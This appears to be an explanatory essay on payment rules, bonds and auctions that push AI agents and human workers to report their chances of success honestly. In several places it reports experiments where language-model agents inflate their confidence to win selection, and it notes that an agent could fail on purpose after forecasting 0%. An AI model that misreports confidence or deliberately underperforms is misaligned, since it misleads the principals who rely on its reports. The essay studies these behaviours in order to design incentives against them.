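Now suppose the agent believes its chance of success is 90% when it is really 40%. It reports 90% and expects $9.10, but receives $5.10 on average. It would have earned $2.50 more on average by reporting 40%, but it has no way of knowing that. A proper scoring rule rewards the agent for reporting what it believes, so an overconfident agent still gives an overconfident report.

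A payment rule can also reward an agent for finding out more before it reports. Suppose an agent that puts its chance of success at 50% could read the code first and learn whether the chance is really 20% or 80%. Its expected payment would rise from $7.50 to $8.40, so reading the code is worthwhile if it costs less than $0.90. There is roughly one proper rule for every strictly convex function. All of these rules reward honesty, but *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* (2024) points out that they differ in how much they reward this kind of effort.

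Overconfidence weakens the incentive to check, even though overconfident agents have the most to gain from checking. Under the Brier rule, an agent that believes its chance of success is q expects perfect information to raise its payment by ηq(1 − q). That is $2.40 if it believes its chance is 40%, but only $0.90 if it believes its chance is 90%.

### When a higher report wins the job

The proof assumes that the score is the agent's only reason to care about its report. If the principal also uses the report to choose an agent, a higher number may win something. Zhou, Zhang and colleagues, in *Strategic Calibration in LLM Multi-Agent Systems*, show how easily this defeats the score. Suppose an agent would miss the cutoff for selection with an honest report but make it by adding d, and that selection is worth b to it. Exaggerating gains b and costs ηd², so it pays whenever

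b > ηd².

If selection is worth $5 and the weight η is $10, an agent that must overstate its confidence by 11 points to be selected gives up 12 cents of its score to gain $5. It would profit from any exaggeration up to √(5/10), or 71 points. Raising η helps only slowly, and the principal would need to set it at $500 to deter every exaggeration of 10 points or more. No finite weight deters every agent, because an agent can be so close to the cutoff that it loses almost nothing by exaggerating and still gains $5.

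Zhou and colleagues tested whether language models exaggerate in this way. Six agents, two each running Qwen3-8B, Qwen3-4B and DeepSeek-V4-Pro, found material for 200 web-search queries, and a coordinator used the contributions of the two most confident agents. The researchers fixed each agent's contribution, evidence and initial confidence, then asked the same model for a final confidence report under different payoffs. The last column covers only agents whose initial confidence was below the cutoff.

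| Payoff described to the model | Change in average report | Agents that crossed the cutoff |
|---|---|---|
| None (simply asked again) | 0 | 0% |
| Benefit from selection | +0.218 | 95.8% |
| Benefit from selection plus Brier payment | +0.070 | 51.6% |

The Brier payment reduced the exaggeration, but about half of these agents still crossed the cutoff. Even this result may overstate how well the rule works. In the published settings, selection and a perfect score were worth the same amount (b = η), so any exaggeration that won a place was profitable, and the agents that held back passed up a gain. When the researchers gave the models a calculator that showed the expected payoff of each possible report, 75.3% crossed. A score that seems to work on today's models could therefore fail as they get better at working out their payoffs.

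### Deducting the benefit of selection

Boutilier (2011), in *Eliciting Forecasts from Self-interested Experts*, proposed a simple fix for cases where the forecaster has a stake in the decision. In the paper's example, a mayor asks a weather forecaster for the chance of rain, then holds a ceremony in the park if the chance is low and in a banquet hall if it is high. The forecaster is related to the hall's owner and gets a small kickback if the mayor hires the hall.

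Suppose the kickback is $50, η is $100 and the mayor hires the hall if the forecast is at least 50%. A forecaster who believes the chance of rain is 30% can report 50%, which lowers her expected score by $4 but earns her the $50 kickback. Under Boutilier's rule, the mayor pays the forecaster the Brier score, minus $50 if the mayor hires the hall. The deduction cancels the kickback, so the forecaster's total payoff depends only on her score, and she again maximizes her expected payoff by reporting what she believes.

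Boutilier proves that every rule that makes honesty optimal in this setting has the same form, a proper score minus the expert's benefit from the decision, so a principal can't avoid the deduction by choosing a different score. Keeping the cutoff secret weakens the motive to exaggerate but doesn't remove it, because a forecaster who can guess roughly where the cutoff is will still distort her report. With the deduction in place, the mayor can keep her cutoff secret as long as the forecaster can later verify which decision the mayor made.

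The forecaster may also refuse to take part. If she thinks the mayor will hire the hall anyway, she can stay silent and keep the $50. To rule this out, an honest forecast must always be worth at least $50 to her. The Brier rule pays least for an honest forecast of 50%, which earns three quarters of η, so η must be at least $67. Boutilier suggests choosing experts who have little at stake, who want the same decision as the principal, or whose job requires them to forecast.

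### Charging for displaced rivals

Another approach charges the winner for the opportunity it takes from others. *Mechanism Design with Execution Uncertainty* (Porter, Ronen and colleagues, 2013) begins with a principal who picks the agent that claims the highest chance of success and pays that agent a fixed sum if it succeeds. If trying costs nothing, every agent will claim a 100% chance. The paper's solution ties the winner's payment to the result and to the next-best agent's offer.

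In one example, a completed task is worth 210. The value of hiring an agent is its chance of success times 210, minus the agent's cost.

| Agent | Cost | Chance of success | Value of hiring it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30 | 50% | 75 |
| 2 | 100 | 100% | 110 |
| 3 | 60 | 90% | 129 |

Agent 3 wins. It receives 210 if it succeeds and nothing if it fails, and in both cases it pays 110, the value of hiring agent 2 instead. Its expected profit is 0.9 × 210 − 110 − 60 = 19, which is the extra value of hiring agent 3 rather than agent 2 (129 − 110). As in a second-price auction, agent 3 can't improve its terms by exaggerating. If its true chance of success were 60%, it would lose 44 on average by winning.

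*Trust-Based Mechanisms for Robust and Efficient Task Allocation* (2014) gives an example in which every agent, including those that don't do the work, receives 0.4 if the task succeeds and pays 0.6 if it fails. So no agent gains by taking the task from a more reliable one.

Porter and colleagues' rule picks the right agent if all the agents know their chances, but the winner could report a different chance and get the same result. Agent 3, for example, could say 100% instead of 90%. This is a drawback if the principal wants to use the number for something else, such as deciding how carefully to check the work.

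Zhou and colleagues combine this charge with Boutilier's deduction and a proper score. In the invented example below, two agents have diagnosed an error and the coordinator will pass one diagnosis to the engineer. A correct diagnosis is worth $10, an agent gets $5 in credits if its diagnosis is selected, and η is $10. Agent A believes its diagnosis has a 60% chance of being right, and its rival reports 70%.

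| Part of A's expected payoff | A reports 60% and loses | A reports 71% and wins |
|---|---|---|
| Benefit of selection | $0 | $5.00 |
| Deduction of that benefit | $0 | −$5.00 |
| Charge for displacing the rival | $0 | −$7.00 |
| Credit if the diagnosis is right | $0 | $6.00 |
| Brier payment | $7.60 | $7.48 |
| Total | $7.60 | $6.48 |

A pays $7 because the rival it displaced claimed a 70% chance of providing $10 of value. A expects only $6 in credit, since it believes its own diagnosis has a 60% chance of being right. It therefore expects to lose $1 by winning, and another 12 cents of its Brier payment by exaggerating.

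With the Brier payment alone, A would gain $4.88 by exaggerating. Adding Boutilier's deduction turns that gain into a 12-cent loss, enough to deter an agent that calculates exactly but perhaps not one that makes small mistakes. The charge and the credit raise the loss to $1.12. In the web-search experiment, they roughly doubled the average penalty for a report that changed who won, from 0.335 to 0.646 of a perfect score.

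These rules don't stop a sincerely overconfident agent from winning. If A believed that its diagnosis had an 80% chance of being right, it would honestly report 80%, win, and expect to gain $1 from the charge and credit. If the true chance were 40%, A would lose $3 on average, and the engineer would get the worse diagnosis.

### Tests of the compensated rules

Zhou and colleagues tested Boutilier's rule and their own on the same six agents and 200 queries, this time with the payoff calculator. The second column shows the average distance between a model's report and its initial confidence.

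| Rule | Distance from initial confidence | Crossed the cutoff | Same selection as with honest reports | Brier score of reports |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brier payment alone | 0.325 | 75.3% | 0% | 0.729 |
| Boutilier's rule | 0.007 | 2.1% | 92.5% | 0.412 |
| Zhou and colleagues' rule | 0.014 | 0.8% | 85.5% | 0.403 |

Both compensated rules nearly eliminated exaggeration. Boutilier's simpler rule kept reports slightly closer to the models' initial confidence and more often led to the same selection as honest reports would have.

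Zhou and colleagues' rule outperformed Boutilier's when software chose the reports using payoff estimates with random errors. With moderate errors, 11.2% of reports changed the selection under Zhou and colleagues' rule, compared with 18.6% under Boutilier's. Boutilier's rule matched that result only when the weight on the score was about eight times as large, which also makes the score payments about eight times as large.

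The calculator made this an easy test. It computed the payoff of each report from the model's own initial confidence, so under either compensated rule the honest report had the highest payoff in the list. A model only had to find the highest payoff and give the report listed beside it. The researchers didn't test the compensated rules on models without the calculator.

Other evidence suggests models would do worse without that help. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *How the Audit Rule Shapes Faithful Factor Explanations in LLMs*, had five Qwen and DeepSeek models choose between truthful and distorted reports. When the models saw each option's expected payoff, they almost always chose the option with the highest one. When they saw only a description of the rules, they chose the truthful report much less often, even where it had the highest expected payoff.

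The reports were honest but inaccurate. Always answering 50% would give a Brier score of 0.25, much better than the models' score of about 0.40 under either compensated rule. Most of the error came from the smaller models. The initial confidence of DeepSeek-V4-Pro scored 0.138, while Qwen3-4B scored 0.528 and Qwen3-8B 0.575. An agent that always claimed certainty and was wrong 55% of the time would score 0.55, about the same as the two Qwen models. Under the payment rules, the models reported their initial confidence almost unchanged, which is what such rules should achieve.

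Honest reports can be useful even when they are this inaccurate, because the coordinator only needs to know which agents are better. In a version of the experiment where software chose the reports with the highest payoff, search quality was 0.328 with the Brier payment alone and 0.452 with Zhou and colleagues' rule, on a scale where 1 is perfect. The gain was larger in a second test, where six specialist agents diagnosed faults in 50 databases and the coordinator picked two of the agents. The picks met the benchmark's success criterion in 63% of cases with the Brier payment alone and 91% with their rule. The agents in that test had much more accurate beliefs, and their honest reports had a Brier score of 0.057.

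Correcting agents' beliefs is separate from getting them to report those beliefs honestly, and it doesn't always improve selection. When the web-search agents deliberated together and revised their confidence, their Brier score improved from 0.414 to 0.198. But search quality under honest reporting fell from 0.453 to 0.364, because the revised beliefs were worse for ranking the agents against each other.

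### The cost of random audits

To pay agents based on a score, the principal has to learn whether each one was right. Zhou and colleagues reduce the cost by checking each agent's contribution with a fixed probability and dividing the payments that depend on the result by that probability. With a 10% audit rate, an agent that honestly reports 40% receives no Brier payment 90% of the time and an average of $76 when it is audited. Its expected payment is still $7.60, so 40% is still its best report.

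Auditing less often makes the actual payments much more erratic. At a 10% audit rate, their variance was 15 times as high as with full auditing in the web-search test and 30 times as high in the database test. In more than half of the cases, the coordinator audited none of the six agents.

The guarantee of honesty assumes that agents care only about their average payment. The models that Barkan and colleagues tested were risk averse, and a risk-averse agent may move its report towards 50% to make its payment more predictable. *The Binarized Scoring Rule* describes a payment rule that avoids this problem. The principal draws a random number between 0 and 1 and pays a fixed prize if the squared error of the forecast is below that number. A better forecast raises the chance of winning the same prize, which is attractive whatever the agent's attitude to risk.

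People don't respond to this rule as the theory predicts. In *Belief Elicitation*, Danz, Vesterlund and Wilson (2020) found that participants given clear information about the rule's incentives made false reports more than 40% of the time, and only 15% of participants consistently told the truth. Participants were most truthful when the researchers withheld the figures on incentives. In the published version (2022), they also had people choose directly among the payoffs the rule offers, and most didn't pick the one that is best in theory. Language models seem to need the opposite, since they did best when a calculator gave them the figures. A proof that honesty is the best strategy doesn't guarantee honest reports, so a principal has to test the rule on the agents that will use it.

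The chance of an audit also must not depend on the report. Zhang and colleagues show why in a setting where a model reports how much each part of its input influenced its answer. The auditor checks a part by changing it and seeing whether the answer changes. Their score is a penalty for error, so an audit can lower the model's payoff but never raise it. When the auditor mostly checked the parts the model called important, a simulated agent that maximised its payoff reported no influence for 37% of the parts it should have reported. Reserving 10% of the audit budget for checks chosen independently of the reports made about 98% of its reports truthful.

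In a task market, the principal normally sees a result only from the agent it hires, so an agent's report affects whether the agent can be scored at all. If the score is a reward, as in Zhou and colleagues' rule, agents have another reason to exaggerate, because only the winner can collect it. The solution is to audit losing bidders too. This took little extra work in the web-search test, where every agent had finished its contribution before reporting its confidence. In the repair market, the principal would have to pay a losing bidder to attempt the job. With six bidders, a 10% chance of auditing each loser, and $20 of computing per attempt, audits would add an average of $10 to the cost of each repair.

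### What the principal has to know

Both compensated rules require the principal to know what selection is worth to the agent. Boutilier shows that if the principal knows this only approximately, the agent's gain from misreporting is still limited. But even a small gain can make a large exaggeration worthwhile, because the cost of exaggerating grows with the square of the exaggeration. In the web-search test, a benefit 5% larger than the deduction would make it worthwhile for an agent to exaggerate by up to √0.05, or 22 points, under Boutilier's rule. With the charge for displacing a rival, I calculate the limit at about 7 points.

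In simulations with no error in the deduction, both rules led to the same selection as honest reports in every case. With a 5% error, Boutilier's rule did so in only about 15% of cases, and Zhou and colleagues' rule did so in 46.5%.

Errors larger than 5% seem likely outside an experiment. A coordinator knows how many credits it gives the agents it selects, but it may not know what a good reputation is worth to an agent's owner or whether training has rewarded the agent for winning work. Zhou and colleagues exclude such outside benefits from their guarantee.

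Lovén and Tarkoma (2026), in *The Endogeneity of Miscalibration*, suggest letting agents exaggerate and raising the cutoff to compensate. With a Brier payment, the principal adds √(b/η) to the cutoff it would use for honest reports. In their example, the principal wants every agent with at least a 40% chance of success, and b/η is 0.09, so the cutoff rises by 30 points to 70%. An agent with a 45% chance gains by claiming 70%, while one with a 35% chance would lose more from its score than it gained from approval. The principal therefore approves exactly the agents it wants without deducting anything.

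This method also requires knowing b, and it works only if approval isn't worth too much. With a 40% threshold, b/η can't exceed 0.36, but in the web-search test it was 1. The reports also become less informative, because every agent with a chance between 40% and 70% reports 70%. The method penalizes agents that don't exaggerate. An agent that honestly reports 60% misses the 70% cutoff, and in the web-search test many models held back from exaggerating when it would have benefited them.

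Zhou and colleagues' guarantee also covers only one round at a time, so it leaves out any effect of today's report on future work, and it doesn't cover agents that collude. It applies only when agents finish their work before they report. If an agent reports first, a Brier payment can reward deliberate failure. An agent with a 40% chance of success can expect $7.60 on average for an honest forecast, but it can collect the full $10 by forecasting 0% and failing on purpose.

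## Contracts that make the agent bear losses

A scoring rule rewards an agent for reporting what it believes, but an agent that sincerely overrates itself will still take work it can't do. A principal can instead demand a performance bond, money that the agent puts up in advance and forfeits if it doesn't complete the task.

Suppose a task pays $1 and costs $0.10 to attempt. Without a bond, the acceptance threshold is 10%, so an agent should accept almost any task. With a $4 bond, the threshold is (4 + 0.10)/(1 + 4), or 82%. Each agent compares the threshold with its own estimate of its chance of success. In the table, the accurate agent has an 80% chance and knows it, while the overconfident agent has a 60% chance and believes it is 90%. Profits are averages per task.

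| Bond | Acceptance threshold | Accurate agent | Overconfident agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10% | Accepts, earns $0.70 | Accepts, earns $0.50 |
| $1 | 55% | Accepts, earns $0.50 | Accepts, earns $0.10 |
| $2 | 70% | Accepts, earns $0.30 | Accepts, loses $0.30 |
| $4 | 82% | Declines | Accepts, loses $1.10 |
| $9 | 91% | Declines | Declines |

Any bond between $3.50 and $8 drives away the better, accurate agent and keeps the worse, overconfident one. Raising the reward doesn't solve this, because the overconfident agent would win the task by asking for less. With a $4 bond, it would accept a reward of $0.56, while the accurate agent would need $1.13.

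A bond sorts agents by confidence, so it works if the more confident agents are also the more capable ones. If every agent overestimated its chances by 20 points, a principal who wanted at least a 70% chance of success could raise the confidence threshold from 70% to 90% by increasing the bond from $2 to $8. An agent with a true 70% chance would then lose $1.80 per task on average, so the arrangement would end once its owner noticed the losses or ran out of money.

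### What a bond can still do

A bond compensates the principal even when it leads to the wrong agent being chosen. If a failed attempt does $4 of damage, the overconfident agent causes an average of $1.60 of damage per task, and the bond covers all of it.

If the bond is larger than the damage, the principal can profit from failures, like the buyer who received the penalties in the earlier auction. It could even post impossible jobs to collect the bonds. Limiting the forfeit to the principal's actual loss would remove that incentive, but someone would have to measure the loss.

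Like the penalty in that auction, a bond uses up the money of bad bidders. But it also keeps out a capable agent whose owner can't spare $4.

Finally, losses can show the owner that the agent is overconfident. An agent with a 60% chance of success fails four out of ten tasks on average. If its chance were 90%, it would fail four or more only about 1% of the time, so ten tasks can be enough to expose the error, at an average cost of $11. Without a bond, the owner could see the same failures but would be making money and have little reason to look.

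### Why a principal may want an overconfident agent

Economic theory gives several reasons why a principal might not want an accurate agent. In the basic model in Santos-Pinto and de la Rosa's survey, the employer is indifferent to risk and the worker dislikes it. The employer knows both the worker's true chance of success and what he believes it to be. If she can observe effort, she should pay an accurate worker a flat wage, because he would demand extra pay for bearing risk. An overconfident worker will accept a large bonus for success and a low wage for failure, since he expects to succeed. In effect, the two are betting on the result, and only the employer knows the true odds.

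An overconfident worker may accept a large bet on his own success. Suppose a worker would do a job for a guaranteed $100, and doubling his pay is worth the same to him whatever amount he starts with (logarithmic utility). His true chance of success is 60%, but he believes it is 90%. The cheapest contract he will accept pays about $120 for success and $20 for failure, which costs the employer about $80 on average instead of $100. A worker who knew the true odds would value this contract the same as a guaranteed $58.

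When the employer can't observe effort, the contract also has to make effort worthwhile. *Overconfidence and moral hazard* (De la Rosa, 2011) identifies two opposing effects. An overconfident worker overvalues payments for success, which favours a bigger bonus. But if he also overestimates how much his effort matters, a smaller bonus is enough to motivate him. Suppose effort costs him $10 and raises his chance of success from 40% to 60%. Ignoring risk, a worker who knows this needs a $50 bonus, but one who thinks effort raises his chance from 41% to 66% needs only $40. With moderate overconfidence, the second effect dominates and the worker bears less risk. With severe overconfidence, the first effect dominates and the employer does better by offering a bigger bonus, which the worker overvalues.

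Overconfidence can also make effort seem unnecessary. If the worker thinks his chance of success is 58% without effort and 68% with it, he needs a $100 bonus to make the effort, and the employer may be worse off than with an accurate worker. A coding agent that trusts its first draft might need a similarly large reward to test it.

Who gains from a worker's overconfidence also depends on who has the bargaining power. Santos-Pinto and de la Rosa explain that if several employers compete for one worker, the employers bid away their profits, and the worker's average pay is the same as if his beliefs were accurate. A moderately overconfident worker can then be better off than an accurate one because he bears less risk.

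Employers may also value overconfidence for its effect on decisions. *Confidence and Organizations* (Espitia, 2024) considers a chief executive who relies on a manager to reward a subordinate. The manager dislikes giving low rewards, even when he sees signs of bad work. If he is overprecise, meaning he puts too much faith in his own observations, he reacts more strongly to them, which can bring his decisions closer to what the chief executive wants. The bonus contracts instead exploit overestimation.

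If success is a matter of opinion, as with a report or a design, the worker also has to predict the employer's evaluation. *Subjective Evaluation Contracts for Overconfident Workers* (Foschi and Santos-Pinto, 2021) shows that a worker who overestimates his chance of success also overestimates his chance of a favourable evaluation. In the model, this overconfidence never makes both the firm and the worker better off, and it can let the firm gain at the worker's expense.

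### An experiment with biased workers

Sautmann (2011), in *Contracts for Agents with Biased Beliefs*, tested whether employers take advantage of workers' overconfidence. In five sessions at New York University, 92 people took a ten-question trivia quiz and guessed their own scores. The quarter who most overestimated their scores and the quarter who most underestimated them became workers, in separate groups, and the rest became employers. On average, the overconfident workers guessed 1.4 points too high and the underconfident workers guessed 2.3 points too low. Employers saw the true scores and the guesses of the workers in their group, but didn't know which worker they were dealing with.

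In each round, an employer offered a worker one wage for high output and another for low output. A worker who accepted could spend 20 points on effort to raise the chance of high output by 30 percentage points. This chance also depended on the worker's quiz score in half of the rounds and on a number assigned by computer in the other half. Workers saw the assigned numbers for their whole group, so misjudging their own ability made no difference in those rounds. The table shows how average results changed, in points, when quiz scores counted instead of assigned numbers. The figures are rounded and cover the first eight rounds of each kind.

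| | Overconfident workers | Underconfident workers | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected wage | −11.2 | +9.4 | −20.6 |
| Worker's expected payoff | −7.8 | +11.5 | −19.3 |
| Employer's expected profit | +7.5 | −16.1 | +23.7 |

Compared with underconfidence, overconfidence lowered wages by 16% and workers' payoffs by 13%, and raised employers' profits by 36%. But more than half of the difference in payoffs, and more than half of the difference in profits, came from underconfident workers holding out for higher pay. The overconfident workers' own loss was about 6%.

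Most employers offered overconfident workers less, without making pay depend more on output. They could have earned more by tying pay more closely to output, because these workers overestimated their chances of high output. Sautmann estimates that the most profitable offer to overconfident workers was 90 points for high output and nothing for low output, compared with 60 and 30 when a computer assigned ability.

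The workers also learned from the three results they saw in every round. Over time, the overconfident ones began to demand more and the underconfident ones less. An employer who profits from a worker's mistake therefore has a reason to hide the results, just as the trucking company Hoffman and Burks studied had little reason to correct its drivers.

### Reckless bids from firms with little to lose

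A bidder can make reckless offers even if it judges its chances perfectly. *Wild Bids. Gambling for Resurrection in Procurement Contracts* (Calveras, Ganuza and Hauk, 2003) models construction firms that have identical costs but different amounts of money. Each firm can declare bankruptcy if a project goes badly, so it can't lose more than it owns.

Suppose a bridge is equally likely to cost $80 million or $120 million. A firm with at least $20 million in assets can absorb the worse result, so it needs $100 million to break even on average. A firm with no assets will bid $80 million, because it breaks even if the bridge costs that much and walks away if it costs more. A firm with $10 million in assets will bid $90 million. The poorest firm wins, and if it walks away, the public buyer has to pay for the unfinished bridge.

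More bidders make this worse in the model. If one firm in ten is too poor to absorb the bad result, the chance that such a firm wins is 27% with three bidders and 65% with ten. Calveras and colleagues caution that real firms differ in their costs, so extra bidders may also include a more efficient one.

In a 1996 American auction of radio frequencies, bidders offered about $10 billion in total. The government let the winners pay later and did not check their credit properly. Many had bid too much, counting on renegotiation or bankruptcy, and several did go bankrupt.

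European Union law requires public buyers to ask for an explanation when a bid looks abnormally low, and lets them reject the bid if the explanation is unsatisfactory. This could expose a firm that plans to abandon the contract, but it may miss an overconfident agent, which would explain its bid sincerely. An agent's low price may also be justified, because some models are much cheaper to run than others.

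### Letting someone else judge the bidder

The United States, Canada and Japan use surety bonds, in which a company called a surety guarantees the contractor's work. If the contractor fails, the surety helps to finish the job or pays the buyer up to the amount of the bond. Because the surety could lose money, it has a strong reason to check the contractor's finances and technical ability before issuing the bond.

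For an overconfident bidder, this differs from a cash bond because the price of the guarantee depends on the surety's estimate. Suppose that, for the two agents facing a $4 bond, a surety knows their true chances, charges each a fair premium in advance and bears the whole loss from any failure.

| | Accurate agent | Overconfident agent |
|---|---|---|
| True chance of success | 80% | 60% |
| Believed chance of success | 80% | 90% |
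| Breakeven bid with a cash bond | $1.13 | $0.56 |
| Surety's premium | $0.80 | $1.60 |
| Breakeven bid with a surety | $1.13 | $1.89 |

The overconfident agent thinks the premium is too high but must pay it to bid, so the accurate agent now wins. This works only if the surety judges agents more accurately than they judge themselves. Insuring the whole loss also gives an agent less reason to work carefully. In the system Calveras and colleagues describe, the contractor remains liable alongside the surety, so it still has some reason to be careful.

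Evidence from public construction suggests that surety bonds help. In *Supplier Selection and Contract Enforcement*, Giuffrida and Rovigatti (2022) studied American federal procurement from 2005 to 2015, using a change in the threshold at which construction contracts needed a bond. Bonds reduced delays by 10.5% and extra costs by 3.7%. After subtracting premiums, this amounts to savings of about 4% of the federal construction budget, and 16% for mid-sized projects. They found suggestive evidence that the gains came from sureties choosing and monitoring contractors. The study doesn't show how many of the prevented failures would have come from overconfidence rather than weak finances or poor management.

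Bonds also keep some bidders out. Calveras and colleagues find that the American practice of guaranteeing the full contract price can be excessive. ENR's *Bonds on Big Projects Often Fall Short of Full Contract Value* reports that states have cut the required cover on large projects, sometimes to a quarter or a third of the cost, to attract more bidders. Another option is to add chance to the auction. *Can Lotteries Improve Procurement Outcomes?* (Estache, Foucart and Serebrisky, 2025) argues that this can reduce the risks from limited liability, presumably because the most reckless bid no longer wins automatically.

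### Who pays when the bidder is software

An AI agent owns nothing unless someone gives it money, and a penalty may not change its behaviour. Wang and colleagues found that models answered nearly every question no matter how large the penalty for a wrong answer. A bond for an AI agent therefore has to influence the people or companies behind it.

The operator who enters the agent in the market is the obvious party to charge for losses, because it chooses the jobs, sees the losses and can have software apply a stricter acceptance threshold. But an operator that is only an account with no assets can, like the penniless construction firm, bid recklessly and leave unless the market collects the bond before work starts.

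Charging the model's developer for failures would put the cost on the company best able to retrain the model. A developer could also learn from thousands of operators' failures, while each operator sees only its own. But the developer doesn't choose the jobs. If it paid for every failure, operators would have little reason to turn down hopeless jobs, and the developer would have to pass the cost on to both careful and careless users.

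An insurer could charge careless operators more, as a surety does, but agents that share a model can all get worse at once. Suppose an insurer covers 1,000 tasks with $4 bonds, and 20% of them normally fail. It expects to pay $800, and if failures are independent, the total will usually be within about $100 of that. If an update to the model doubles the failure rate, the insurer pays about $1,600. A construction surety rarely has to worry about all its contractors getting worse at the same time. An insurer of agents would need to limit its total coverage for agents that use the same model and reassess its premiums after each update.

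### Agents that learn from profit and loss

Two simulated markets from 2026 test whether losses can remove or correct bad bidders when the bidders are language models. In Qi, Su and colleagues' *Economy of Minds*, agents bid for the right to take the next step in a task. The winner pays its bid to the agent that took the previous step, and the agent that earns the final reward keeps it. The system replaces agents that run out of money, often by rewriting a bankrupt agent's instructions to create a new one.

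Agents in this market do not learn to bid. Each new agent gets a permanent bid slightly above its rivals' bids, so it wins its first auction and its ability is tested. Every newcomer therefore behaves as if it were overconfident, and the bad ones go bankrupt. With agents built on Llama 3.1 8B and restricted to short answers, accuracy on mathematics problems rose from 15.9% to 57.0% in the best run. The average was 43.9%, below the 51.9% that the same model scores without these restrictions. In a real market, principals would have to pay for the newcomers' failures.

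In Gemp, Trivedi and colleagues' *Decentralized LLM Workflows via Sequential Auctions* (2026), each agent buys an unfinished task from the previous agent, works on it and auctions the result to the next. The purchase price works like a bond, because the buyer loses it if nobody wants the result. The language model stays fixed, but a small separate network learns from past profits what a task is worth to the agent and how far below that value to bid. The bids don't depend on the model's stated confidence, because Gemp and colleagues consider it too unreliable.

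They tested this on questions whose answers were spread across several collections of documents. The table compares single agents that searched for the answers themselves with markets using two learning methods. All the agents in the markets ran on Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite.

| Who did the work | Success rate | Cost per task |
|---|---|---|
| One agent, Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 48.4% | 0.035¢ |
| One agent, Gemini 3.1 Pro | 78.8% | 1.060¢ |
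| Market, value and bid learned separately | 73.4% | 0.102¢ |
| Market, bid learned from overall profit | 40.0% | 0.053¢ |

The first market performed almost as well as the larger model at about a tenth of the cost. The second did worse than a single agent because its agents learned to bid too little. As competition increased, profits fell below their earlier average even when a higher bid won, and the agents treated this as a reason to bid less. Learning from profit and loss can therefore correct agents' overconfidence, but it can also make them too cautious.

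The agents also did not judge each task entirely by themselves. A central language model rated how relevant each agent was to the task, from 0 to 10, and the agents based their bids on these ratings. The experiment therefore only partly tests the idea that markets work by using what agents privately know about themselves.

The market also needs the right amount of competition. In a simulated translation network, Gemp and colleagues first allowed only one agent to offer each translation. Where an agent had no rival, it could buy the task for almost nothing. The agents before it then couldn't cover their costs and went bankrupt, and the market collapsed. With two agents for each translation, two of the four learning methods kept the market going, and with four agents, all of them did. But exact copies of an agent would bid against each other until none made a profit, so they would have no reason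 to take part. Gemp and colleagues assume that agents work one after another and care only about the current transaction, and they leave collusion and malicious bidding to future work.

A companion paper, Trivedi, Eisenstein and colleagues' *Price of Anarchy of First-Price Auctions in Agentic Markets* (2026), calculates how much value such auctions can lose when bidders shade their bids. The auctions always achieve at least 63% of the best possible value. If at least two bidders always value the task at half or more of the average top value, the guarantee rises to 82%.

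These guarantees assume that no agent bids more than the task is worth to it, but an overconfident agent does. Gemp and colleagues' learning method would gradually lower that agent's valuation, because the agent would keep winning and seeing its losses. An agent that undervalues its work, however, might never win, and would then get no results it could use to correct its valuation. Trivedi and colleagues suggest that the platform could also filter out weak agents before bidding starts, but the platform would need its own way of identifying them.

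## Track records, recalibration and training

A platform can use agents' past results to identify the weak ones and to correct the chances of success that agents predict. This correction is called recalibration. If an agent has given each of 100 jobs a 90% chance of success and completed 60 of them, the principal should treat its next 90% prediction as 60%.

Recalibration can change which agent wins an auction. If the platform had treated agent A's 90% estimate as 60% in the earlier auction, agent B would have won. Recalibration can also stop A from taking jobs it is likely to fail. If A has succeeded at only 40% of the jobs it rated at 70%, its next 70% estimate is lowered to 40%, which is below a 50% acceptance threshold.

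As long as an agent's higher claims have come true more often than its lower ones, the correction doesn't change how the agent's own jobs rank. It also can't separate two jobs that the agent gave the same number. If A gives both a simple repair and a hopeless one a 90% chance of success, the correction lowers both to 60%.

A principal can gain some information by keeping separate records for different kinds of work. Suppose A succeeds at half of the database repairs it gives a 90% chance of success, and at 75% of the web pages it gives an 80% chance. The corrected figures rank the web pages first, reversing A's order. But they don't show which database repairs will fail, and each record contains fewer results.

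### How Agora corrects confidence

*Agora*, the test auction in which uncalibrated bidding did badly on visual problems, uses separate corrections of this kind. A planning model first splits a question into at most four steps, because a longer plan is more likely to fail after an early mistake. Software merges closely connected steps into units, and each candidate model rates its confidence in each unit from 0 to 1.

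*Agora* corrects these ratings in two stages. The first correction comes from public tests with known answers, with separate settings for each cluster of similar tasks. The second adjusts the result during use:

log odds after = α × (log odds before) + β.

The log odds of a probability p are log(p/(1 − p)). Whenever feedback shows whether an answer was right, the system shifts α and β in the direction that would have improved the forecast. Without reliable feedback, it uses only the first correction.

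The model with the highest score gets the unit:

score = p^γ − w × cost.

Here p is the corrected probability, and cost combines the model's token price and its speed on a scale from 0 to 1. The user chooses w, the weight on cost. Setting γ below 1 makes small differences between high probabilities matter less. With γ = 1 and w = 0.001, a model with an 80% chance and a cost of 0.8 scores higher than one with a 60% chance and a cost of 0.2. If w is raised to 0.5, the cheaper model scores higher, at 0.50 to 0.40.

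The table shows accuracy when cost was only a tie-breaker. On each test, all the routers chose between the same two models. Some of the other routers try one model first and move to the second if the answer looks unreliable.

| Test | Best single model | Best other router | Auction with raw confidence | Agora |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2025 (mathematics) | 89.5% | 89.5% | 90.0% | 93.3% |
| MMLU-Pro (many subjects) | 68.1% | 69.3% | 67.5% | 71.9% |
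| SciCode (scientific programming) | 44.2% | 45.4% | 42.3% | 44.4% |
| SPIQA (scientific papers, strict marking) | 48.2% | 45.6% | 46.9% | 56.9% |
| MathVision (visual mathematics) | 53.3% | 54.6% | 49.3% | 55.3% |

Corrected confidence beat raw confidence on all five tests, which is good evidence that an auction needs calibration. The evidence that the auction beats other routers is weaker. Agora's lead on AIME is about one question out of 30. Its 71.9% on MMLU-Pro depends on feedback from the correct answers, which a real user wouldn't have. Without that feedback it scored 70.7%, compared with 70.0% for splitting the questions into steps without an auction.

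SPIQA provides the best evidence for the auction, because the test itself divides the work into finding material and reasoning about it. Of the two models, Grok was much better at finding material and Qwen was somewhat better at reasoning. Agora sent 81% of the searches to Grok and the harder 32% of the reasoning to Qwen.

The first correction used data that included other SPIQA questions, so the task was familiar. On SciCode, the corrections came from competitive programming rather than scientific code, and Agora beat the best single model by only 0.2 points. Once a system detects that its tasks have changed, it can fall back on the strongest model or require a larger lead before choosing another.

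Past results may also make the models' own confidence unnecessary. On MuSiQue, a set of multi-step questions, Agora scored 54.3 out of 100 for overlap with the right answer. A router that chose a model by looking up the most similar past question scored 54.1 without using either model's confidence.

### Weighing price against quality

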